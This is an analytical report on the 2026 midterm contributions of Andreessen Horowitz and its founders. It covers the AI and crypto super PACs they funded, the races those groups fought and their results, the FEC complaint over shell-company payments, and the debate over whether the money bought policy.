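OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, ranks people individually. Its figures, published on October 31 in MarketWatch's *These 10 megadonors have spent a total of $1 billion* (2026), cover contributions to super PACs and other outside groups.

| Rank | Donor | Contributions to outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elon Musk | $445.5 million |
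| 2 | Richard Uihlein | $142.0 million |
| 3 | Jeff Yass | $109.0 million |
| 4 | Michael Bloomberg | $82.9 million |
| 5 | Miriam Adelson, a Republican donor | $66.1 million |
| 6 (tie) | Marc Andreessen | $55.8 million |
| 6 (tie) | Ben Horowitz | $55.8 million |

The founders' entries total $111.6 million, which would put them third, just ahead of Yass. One Nation is missing because the list covers only individuals. Soros is missing too, probably because his company and a nonprofit made nearly all the contributions the Times credited to him.

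OpenSecrets' total for each founder is about $12 million more than his known share of the gifts since January 2025, which is about $44 million. The difference is close to half of what a16z gave the Fairshake network in November 2024. OpenSecrets therefore seems to count that gift toward the 2026 elections, as the Times did, even though Cameron describes the list as covering the 2025–2026 cycle.

The firm or its founders probably gave $1.5 million to only one of two Republican congressional super PACs, rather than to each. OpenSecrets classified 12.4% of each founder's money, or about $6.9 million, as going to Republican or right-leaning groups. MAGA Inc. received $6 million of that from each man. That leaves about $1.8 million from the two men combined for all other such groups, which is less than the $3 million that two gifts would require.

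Even figures from the same organization can differ by date. Cameron's November 4 article gave OpenSecrets' total for Bloomberg as $57.9 million, $25 million less than the OpenSecrets figure MarketWatch had reported four days earlier. The lower total put Bloomberg below Adelson instead of in fourth place. Cameron may have used older data.

In the Brennan Center's *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, Brunet (2026) examined the kinds of donors among the top 40 midterm donors since the *Citizens United* ruling of 2010, rather than their ranking in a single year. Crypto donors have become much more prominent in that group, while labor has disappeared from it. The center published the study on October 27, so it could not include gifts from the last days of the campaign.

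### What the December reports added

Post-election reports due on December 3 showed that Musk gave another $41 million in the final days of the campaign, for a total of $486 million, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). That total roughly equals the $445.6 million on the Times's donor list plus the $41 million, so it probably leaves out most of the state giving in the $474 million count.

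News coverage through December 4 did not include a new total for a16z and its founders. The latest total is $116.4 million, from the final Times list, which runs through October 14. They would have needed to give another $370 million after that date to pass Musk. Their fourth place is less certain, since Yass was only $6 million behind and could have passed them with one late gift. To reach third, they would have needed to give over $21.5 million more than One Nation in the same period.

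Anyone updating the total from the December reports will have to check the date of each contribution. If a16z again made a large gift right after the election, as it did in 2024, those reports would include it, but the Times's method would count it toward 2028.

Some late gifts are also hard to assign to a donor. *‘Nonpolitical’ Voter Registration Group Gave $1.5 Million to GOP Super PAC* (Moore, 2026), citing a new filing, reported that a voter registration group called Ready to Register gave $1.5 million to Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican super PAC, on October 21. According to a signup page on the group's website, Musk's super PAC, America PAC, paid for the page. This link does not prove that the $1.5 million was Musk's.

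Legum counted $1.4 billion in dark money in the midterms and argued that the top donor is therefore unknown. He may be right, but Musk's lead makes it hard for a16z and its founders to be that donor. To match him, they would have had to give at least $329 million in secret by mid-October, nearly a quarter of the dark money Legum counted. According to Stanciuc's account of the Times analysis, Musk also made dark money donations, so they would have needed to give even more.

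## What did the two industry super PACs do with the money?

Leading the Future and Fairshake received $97.5 million of the $115.5 million in the Times tally. Both networks pool their donors' money, so nobody can trace the spending on a particular advertisement or race to Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The filings only allow an estimate of how much of each network's money came from the firm and its founders.

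| Network | Funds by June 2026 | From a16z and its founders | Share | Spent on races by mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | $50 million | 66% | $36.0 million |
| Fairshake | $204.3 million | $47.5 million | 23% | $154.5 million |

The June totals come from Citation Needed. Fairshake's total equals its spending plus its remaining cash, so it probably includes money left over from 2024. If each donor had paid for spending in proportion to its share of each super PAC's total, a16z and its founders would have covered about $24 million of Leading the Future's spending on races and $36 million of Fairshake's.

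### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent the most on the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where it targeted Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the AI super PACs aimed to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, which made Bores an obvious choice.

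Bores's biggest outside supporter was Public First, a rival network that started a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence. Public First favors stronger AI safeguards and has one super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart.

Public First's funding is harder to trace because its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving the nonprofit $20 million, according to WYSU (2026). Citation Needed calls Anthropic the network's chief funder, but Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. Carson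 said that employees of OpenAI, Google and other companies had donated too, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website.

The two networks disagree less about regulation than their fight over Bores suggests. According to the same article, both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. They differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

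Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses FEC filings through November 11. Sledge's combined count for the two main networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that all the super PACs favoring AI safety spent a total of $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

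Think Big paid for many negative ads. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote in a field of five.

Bores lost the primary, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Lasher, held similar views on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). After the primary, he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

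The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash brought him close to winning. But Calvin is a critic of the network, and the $19 million that Bores's supporters were spending could also explain his rise.

Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that the network had hoped to claim credit for electing a prominent supporter of AI regulation.

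Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of Leading the Future, said only that it would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." An article reposted on Encode AI's website cited a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. The filings support that prediction because the $8.2 million spent against Bores was essentially all the network spent opposing candidates.

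### Leading the Future's other races

Apart from the Bores race, the network spent its money supporting candidates. PaidForPolitics lists these as the largest totals for the primaries and general election combined.

| Candidate | Race | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | Senate, South Carolina | $2.3 million |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Democrat | House, Illinois 2nd | $1.4 million |
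| Julia Letlow, Republican | Senate, Louisiana | $1.2 million |
| Melissa Bean, Democrat | House, Illinois 8th | $1.1 million |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat | House, Utah 1st | $1.1 million |
| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | House, New York 15th | $1.1 million |

The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Before the March primary in Texas, the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling House candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." It mentioned technology investment as a way to "defeat China" but did not mention AI explicitly, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. In Illinois that month, AI and crypto super PACs ran advertisements promising to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, Fortune (2026) reported. These groups and American Mission had some of the same donors.

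The network also spent $509,000 to help Republican Laurie Buckhout in her North Carolina primary, but she lost to Democrat Don Davis in November.

#### Little spending in close general elections

In July, Leading the Future still had $31 million available for the fall, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent relatively little of that money in contested races. Sledge found that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections by late October.

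Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. It spent about 31% of that, or $2.3 million, in competitive races, all of it in the contest involving Graham, a sitting senator.

Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." PaidForPolitics lists $2.3 million in support for Graham from American Mission, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. The second super PAC may explain much of the difference.

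The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept, which published Sledge's article, that AI companies had underestimated public hostility to data centers and to AI itself. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned a poll of likely voters in three states. About three quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate.

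There are plausible explanations besides public opinion. The network already made a practice of supporting candidates in safe seats, and it may have been saving money for later elections. A small group of allies can be enough to block a bill, and Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress."

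### Payments through two Delaware companies

Leading the Future's two affiliates paid almost all their money to two new Delaware companies. The filings list the network's donors but contain little information about the businesses that made and placed its advertisements.

Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the affiliates on May 5, 2026, and announced it in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). The amounts later grew considerably.

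| Affiliate | Company | Paid by the time of the complaint | Share of the affiliate's payments | Paid by October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants | Over $6.4 million | 96.8% | $21.3 million |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group | Over $4.1 million | 94.4% | $17.4 million |

The October figures come from The Intercept's reporting, as summarized by Bot Mutiny. They total $38.7 million, more than the $36 million the affiliates reported spending for and against candidates. The total can be higher because the payments also covered services such as consulting.

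Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies are shells that hide who did the work. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, it notes that both formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions of dollars on advertising. The companies' official addresses are mail centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complainants doubt that such new companies could provide so many different services themselves. They say the law requires a committee to name the real suppliers when it pays them through a shell company.

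Campaign Legal Center suggests two possible motives. Suppliers may not want the public to know that they work for opponents of AI regulation. Political consultants, who usually work for only one party, could also lose clients by working for a network that supports both.

Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. No authority has ruled on the complaint, and in October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on it. The dispute does not affect the Times tally, which counts only contributions.

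### Fairshake's largest races

Fairshake and its affiliates spent $154.5 million, over four times as much as Leading the Future. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, broke down most of it by party:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | About $75 million |
| Supporting Democrats | About $30 million |
| Opposing Democrats, including in primaries | About $36 million |
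| Opposing Dan Osborn, an independent | $13.5 million |

Through July, the AI and crypto networks' Republican and Democratic affiliates had spent almost equal amounts. By November, Fairshake had spent about two and a half times as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats, mainly because of one Senate race in Ohio.

The following totals cover all crypto super PACs. Fairshake accounts for most of their spending overall.

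| Race | Position of the crypto super PACs | Amount | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | For Jon Husted, against Sherrod Brown | $64 million | Brown |
| Nebraska Senate | Mainly against Dan Osborn | Almost $14 million | Pete Ricketts |
| Illinois Senate primary | Against Juliana Stratton | $10.3 million | Stratton |
| Kentucky Senate primary | For Andy Barr | Nearly $8 million | Barr |
| Illinois 7th District primary | Against La Shawn Ford | $2.5 million | Ford |
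| Florida 24th District primary | Against Oliver Gilbert | $2.1 million | Gilbert |
| Wisconsin 1st District | For Bryan Steil, against Mitchell Berman | $1.9 million | Berman |

Stratton, Barr, Ford and Gilbert all went on to win in November.

The Ohio result was the worst for Fairshake's reputation. In 2024 it had spent $40 million to defeat Brown, and it claimed credit when he lost his Senate seat. Brown then ran in the special election for JD Vance's former seat. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), he won even though the crypto industry spent more to stop him than it had ever spent on a single race.

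The loss in Wisconsin was much cheaper, but it deprived the industry of an important ally, Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. In Nebraska, the industry kept a friendly member of the Senate Banking Committee when Ricketts won a surprisingly close race. Barr's victory added another ally in the Senate.

### Did most of the money back winners or losers?

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Fairshake claimed a 91% success rate after the 2024 elections.

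White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, published on November 13, examined the same record in two other ways. She separated races with a clear or likely favorite from competitive ones, and she looked at how much money went to winners and losers.

| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
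| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All races | 84 of 92 | 91% |

The overall success rate White calculated nearly matches Fairshake's own figure, but they disagree about what it means. Fairshake supported the favorite in four fifths of the races she counted, so a high success rate was almost guaranteed.

White found that Fairshake spent about half of the $154.5 million backing losing candidates, although it lost only eight races. It spent an average of nearly $10 million per loss, compared with less than $1 million per win.

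Ohio strongly affects this result. If Fairshake supplied nearly all of the $64 million spent there, then roughly 80% to 85% of its money elsewhere backed winners. But leaving Ohio out would be misleading, because Fairshake chose to spend more on that race than on any other.

White concluded that most of the money in competitive races backed losers, but this applies more clearly to general elections than to primaries. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64%, supported the winning side. Fairshake lost three of four competitive general elections.

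White puts spending on Fairshake's three general election losses at $58.6 million, less than the $64 million she gives for Ohio alone. The two figures must cover different sets of spending.

#### Was there a backlash against crypto and AI money?

White sees the November losses as evidence that voters were reacting against heavy technology spending, rather than just preferring strong candidates. Another explanation is that Democrats did very well nationally. The super PACs that spent heavily on Republicans mostly backed losers, whether or not the groups had anything to do with technology.

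PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) compares how much of each group's spending in decided general election races supported the winning side.

| Group | Mainly supports | Spending in decided races | Backed the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinSenate | Democrats | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Democrats | $275.8 million | 91% |
| Defend American Jobs (Fairshake) | Republicans | $72.5 million | 22% |
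| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republicans | $221.5 million | 4% |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republicans | $345.1 million | 3% |
| MAGA Inc. | Republicans | $41.3 million | 1% |
| America PAC (Musk) | Republicans | $86.7 million | 1% |

Fairshake's Republican affiliate did better than the main Republican groups, though probably because of Nebraska. The network's $13.5 million against Osborn there could account for most of the $15.9 million the affiliate spent on the winning side.

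Primaries are a better test of a backlash because the candidates belong to the same party. In competitive primaries, 64% of the crypto industry's spending went toward the result it wanted, which does not suggest that voters routinely punished candidates for its support. Its attacks on Stratton, Ford and Gilbert failed, but Barr and others won with its help. Many advertisements did not mention crypto, so some voters may not have known who was paying for them.

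According to the same scorecard site, the Leading the Future side spent $6.8 million in decided general election races, and 69% of that money backed winners. The other 31%, about $2.1 million, is close to the amount the site lists for Graham. Leading the Future's better success rate therefore mostly reflects its decision to avoid close races.

### What can a win rate show about influence?

A win rate does not show whether the money changed a result, because safe candidates would probably have won without it. A loss does not prove that the advertising had no effect, since Husted might have lost by more without the crypto industry's help. Super PACs spend the most when they think a candidate is in trouble, which can make large spending look ineffective. A fair test would compare similar races with and without the spending, but there are few races like Ohio's.

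Win rates also don't measure any effect on politicians who never face an attack. The Argument concluded that Fairshake's successful 2024 campaigns against Brown, Katie Porter and Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman, probably made many other candidates reluctant to support crypto regulation. Campaign Legal Center similarly argues that outside money influences who can run and what winners do in office.

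This kind of influence depends on reputation, so the 2026 losses could weaken it. White argues that lawmakers have less reason to fear Fairshake after Brown's return. Bores's defeat is a more complicated warning, because a legislator who proposes AI rules might face millions of dollars in attacks but could also attract even more money in support.

Winning elections is also only a way for the two networks to influence legislation. Crypto's wins in 2024 did not stop the Senate from blocking the CLARITY Act in September 2026, before the general election could remove any of the industry's allies. Votes on such bills in the next Congress will be a better measure of what the two networks gained than their success rates in November.

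## Why did the firm and its founders give so much, and what do critics say?

Andreessen Horowitz says it makes political contributions to protect startups from bad regulation and from large competitors with more influence in Washington. Critics say that the giving serves the firm's own investments, that it buys policy, and that sums this large distort elections whatever the motive.

### The firm's case

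Accounts of the Times's May article do not quote a reply from Andreessen Horowitz, but the firm had already explained its political giving several times on its website.

In his December 2023 statement, Horowitz wrote, "We are non-partisan, one issue voters." He said the firm would support candidates who wanted an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies." He thought good regulation had helped the internet grow in the 1990s, while bad regulation had killed the nuclear power industry and made climate change worse. He argued that AI should have to obey the law, but that the government should not regulate the mathematics, computing power or research methods behind it.

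Horowitz also argued that startups needed a voice because "Big Tech" already had one and used it to protect its monopolies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that startups that become dominant then help write rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow, while startups, which they call "Little Tech," rarely show up in Washington to object. They called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to these companies. Their complaints included investigations of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop startups as customers, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. They promised to judge politicians "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues."

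Less than two weeks later, the founders backed Trump. They warned that President Biden's regulators could crush startups and said "the future of our business," of new technology and of the country was at stake, according to Fortune (2024). That October, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife also planned a "significant" donation to Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris. He described the gift as personal and called Harris a great friend, Carson and McBride (2024) reported. The gift suggests that Horowitz was not a committed partisan. It also doesn't fit a one-issue rule, because Harris was vice president in the administration he had just accused of threatening startups.

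The founders' gifts to MAGA Inc. are also hard to reconcile with that rule, because the group backs candidates who support Trump's whole agenda. Fairshake and Leading the Future, which received most of the money, fit the rule much better.

#### One national AI law

On AI, the firm mainly wants Congress, not the states, to set the rules for developing models. Perault (2025) made the firm's case in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, six months before Leading the Future launched. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, and it can assign engineers to adapt its products to each state's law. A startup may have no full-time lawyer, and its engineers would have to stop working on the product. Perault concluded that differing state laws would burden large companies but could "cripple" small ones. He also warned that users would turn to foreign products, possibly from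 China or Russia, if American developers fell behind.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a division of labor. Congress would regulate how companies develop models. States could still punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud or discrimination, and might take the lead in areas like insurance and education. The firm also supports some new federal requirements:

- Developers of the more powerful base models would disclose basic facts, such as who built the model, when they released it and what it is for.
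- AI services would give parents controls over their children's use and have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- A federal office would test models for national security risks, such as helping with biological attacks.

The proposed disclosures are modest and would not include safety test results. California adopted a law in September 2025 that requires developers of highly advanced models to publish transparency and safety reports, according to The Daily Upside, a business newsletter. Because that law regulates developers, the firm's plan would probably override at least part of it.

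Some other startup advocates agree with a16z. Engine's *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* calls overriding state AI laws "a key priority for startups" because following many different rules is costly. But nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican opposing such efforts, The Daily Upside reported. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also defended his state's right to regulate AI.

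### Does the giving serve the firm's investments?

The firm nearly concedes this charge. Its founders said their business was at stake in 2024, and complained that the proposed capital gains tax would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture capital industry. About 40% of the firm's new capital in 2026 is going to AI, and it has invested in at least 142 AI companies, according to the Revolving Door Project. Lighter regulation would probably make many of those stakes more valuable.

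The firm says its interests match the public's. In the *Roadmap*, a16z says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if AI companies boomed on unsafe products and then collapsed. That incentive is real but limited, because venture funds usually earn most of their profit from a few big successes. They can absorb many failures and still do well even if some of their companies cause harm.

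Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a group critical of the firm. They include AI companion apps linked to suicide and a platform hosting thousands of models for making deepfakes, mostly of identifiable women. Johnston chose the most notorious cases, so the survey is not representative of the firm's whole portfolio, but these cases are enough to show that a long investment horizon has not kept the firm away from harmful products.

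The firm's claim to speak for "Little Tech" is weaker than its claim to take a long view. The firm has invested in OpenAI, which Campaign Legal Center says is worth close to $1 trillion, and Andreessen sits on Meta's board. The founders complained that big companies strangle startups, but also that regulators stop those companies from buying startups. Such sales are one of the main ways venture investors make money.

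The firm's lobbying also went beyond protecting small companies. A16z paid a California firm to lobby against SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI models, according to the Revolving Door Project. Few small companies build such models. A16z can argue that rules for the leading models also affect startups that build products on them, but that differs from the argument about startups without lawyers.

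John O'Farrell objects to the firm's methods more than its motives. He became the first general partner that a16z hired from outside in 2010 and resigned in May 2025. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, an essay for the Times, O'Farrell (2026) conceded that bad regulation "could hobble a transformative technology." He still has money in the firm's funds, with large positions in AI and crypto, so he would share in any profits from lighter regulation. This makes it harder to dismiss his criticism as self-interested. He also disclosed that he might help pay for efforts to expose the AI lobby.

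Many companies, unions and other groups give money to candidates who would help them, so self-interest alone does not make a16z unusual. The more serious question is whether the firm got something in return.

### Did the money buy policy?

Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's spending on Trump after the 2024 election brought clear "returns" in policy, and that the industry then turned to Congress. Engadget wrote that a16z's "spending is paying off," but added that donations alone could not explain the policy changes. This table compares the policies and posts that critics cite with the firm's and founders' largest midterm gifts.

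| Policy or post | Date | Large gifts in earlier months | Large gifts in the same month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI | January 20, 2025 | Over $23 million | None known |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drops its lawsuit against Coinbase | February 2025 | Over $23 million | None known |
| Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws | December 2025 | About $54 million | About $24 million to Fairshake and its affiliates |
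| Andreessen joins the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | March 2026 | About $103 million | $6 million to MAGA Inc. and nearly $900,000 to the Republican National Committee |

The dates weaken the case that midterm gifts bought the first two decisions. Andreessen gave his first $3 million to MAGA Inc. in spring 2025, after both decisions. The only large midterm gift before them went to the crypto network Fairshake, which does not work for Trump. An official could still have acted in the hope of a later gift, but the dates cannot show that.

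The midterm total leaves out the founders' donations in the 2024 campaign. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC, and $844,600 to a joint fundraising committee for Trump and the Republican Party, according to the Revolving Door Project. If donations influenced the decisions of early 2025, these are more likely to have done so than most of the $115.5 million.

The order on state laws and Andreessen's council seat both came after much larger gifts. That timing is consistent with influence, but also with the administration having wanted both anyway.

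#### Agreement and direct advice

There is good evidence that the administration wanted them. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, noted that the firm's preference for minimal AI regulation matched the administration's own. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, seven months before Leading the Future received its first $25 million.

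However, the founders may have helped shape the administration's views. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, advising on policy and hiring. The May article in the Times, quoted on NHacker Next, reported that he informally advised Musk's Department of Government Efficiency and that two former a16z partners took senior government jobs. One of them, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office. Another former partner, Sriram Krishnan, advised the White House on AI until June 2026.

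The firm also gave policy advice directly. In March 2025, it announced that it had sent proposals to the White House science office (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*). Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that top White House officials considering moves that could affect AI companies regularly made their first outside call to a16z, usually to Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. According to the Revolving Door Project, one former official told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any AI proposal.

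The same group cites Bloomberg reporting that a16z influenced the December 2025 order's contents. A month before Trump signed it, Andreessen wrote on X that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer." This is strong evidence that the firm influenced policy, but not that its donations were the reason. Officials may have called McCune because they agreed with him, because they knew his colleagues, or because the founders were major donors.

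Several other donors gave MAGA Inc. more than a16z's founders did, so the size of the founders' gifts does not explain why a16z got the first call. Donations may still have helped a16z get a hearing, but its relationships and expertise probably mattered more after that.

Andreessen was also a plausible choice for the council seat even without the gifts, because he is a prominent technology investor who had worked on the transition. The council only advises the president, though the Revolving Door Project argues that it lets members lobby him without going through professional lobbyists.

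#### Congress and the states

About 84% of the money went to networks that mainly try to influence Congress, so any effect should show up there. The results so far are mixed. The crypto industry won passage of the GENIUS Act in 2025, but the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws that year and later blocked the CLARITY Act.

The founders gave Leading the Future its second $25 million in February 2026, after the executive order. The order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws, but the national standard that a16z wants needs an act of Congress. That need explains the donation better than repayment for the order does, because Leading the Future was the wrong group to repay. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) similarly reported that AI donors hoped to influence bills then being developed in Congress.

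Lobbying is a simpler explanation than campaign money for the outcome of New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others had significantly narrowed it, according to the Revolving Door Project. A16z paid one lobbying firm $50,000 to work on the bill, a tiny fraction of its campaign contributions.

O'Farrell thinks the campaign money works mainly through fear. He believes Leading the Future wants to "intimidate politicians" who take AI regulation too seriously, and he summed up its attacks on Alex Bores as "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." This kind of influence is hard to prove or rule out because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

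Despite this fear, Illinois passed a law similar to the RAISE Act in 2026. Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, even supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network, another group that a16z belongs to, criticized it. The Revolving Door Project cites a Puck journalist who thought a16z was trying to "hedge its bets."

### Does the size of the giving distort elections?

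A donation can distort an election even if the donor gets no favor in return. Public Citizen found that corporations had put $517 million into the midterms by the end of March 2026, compared with $461 million in the whole 2024 cycle and $184 million in the 2022 midterms. The group calls networks like Fairshake and Leading the Future "corporate supremacist" because they put their donors' business interests above either party, and it says their money can "drown out the voices of real voters."

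Campaign Legal Center makes the same argument about AI. It says industry money pushes aside public concerns, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. The poll is weak evidence for this, since people can oppose a nearby data center and still want one national AI law. Voters' concerns still came up in the campaign, as in Annie Andrews's Senate race in South Carolina.

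O'Farrell predicted in June that the AI industry's spending would fail because Americans distrust the wealthy and worry about AI. Bores lost his primary later that month, but by October Sledge reported that AI super PACs had changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Fairshake's costly losses in November are good evidence against the claim that large donors can choose who wins, but they do not show that the money had no effect on what candidates talked about or who decided to run.

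The total also looks smaller next to other spending. Astral Codex Ten noted that Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 election and $12 billion on almonds that year, and asked why industries with so much at stake spend so little on politics. A16z and its founders gave nearly 10% of the 20 largest donors' total on the August Times list, which RecentlyHeard reposted, and about 6% on the final list ($116.4 million of about $1.95 billion). But one donor can dominate a narrow issue when few others are spending on it. A16z and its founders provided two thirds of Leading the Future's money, which matters more for AI policy than their share of all election spending.

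O'Farrell's account of the Bores campaign is evidence against the argument, often made by defenders of unlimited spending, that it gives voters more information. He wrote that the advertisements made "little mention of A.I.," although AI was the reason for the attacks. One focused on claims, which Bores called false, that he had made money developing technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Voters who saw it learned nothing about the policy disagreement behind it.

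O'Farrell also opposed the spending by Bores's supporters. "Huge political spending is toxic to our democracy," he wrote. He wanted the industry to pay for AI courses for politicians and the public, cancer research, and policy institutes that study problems such as job losses. The founders' case for "Little Tech" suggests they might refuse because larger companies and supporters of regulation could keep giving even if they stopped.

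Campaign Legal Center wants the law to require more transparency and stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and to end unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. Public Citizen supports the DISCLOSE Act, the Abolish Super PACs Act and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. The donors' names were already public, so more disclosure would have made little difference to the $115.5 million. Only a limit on contributions to super PACs would have stopped most of it.
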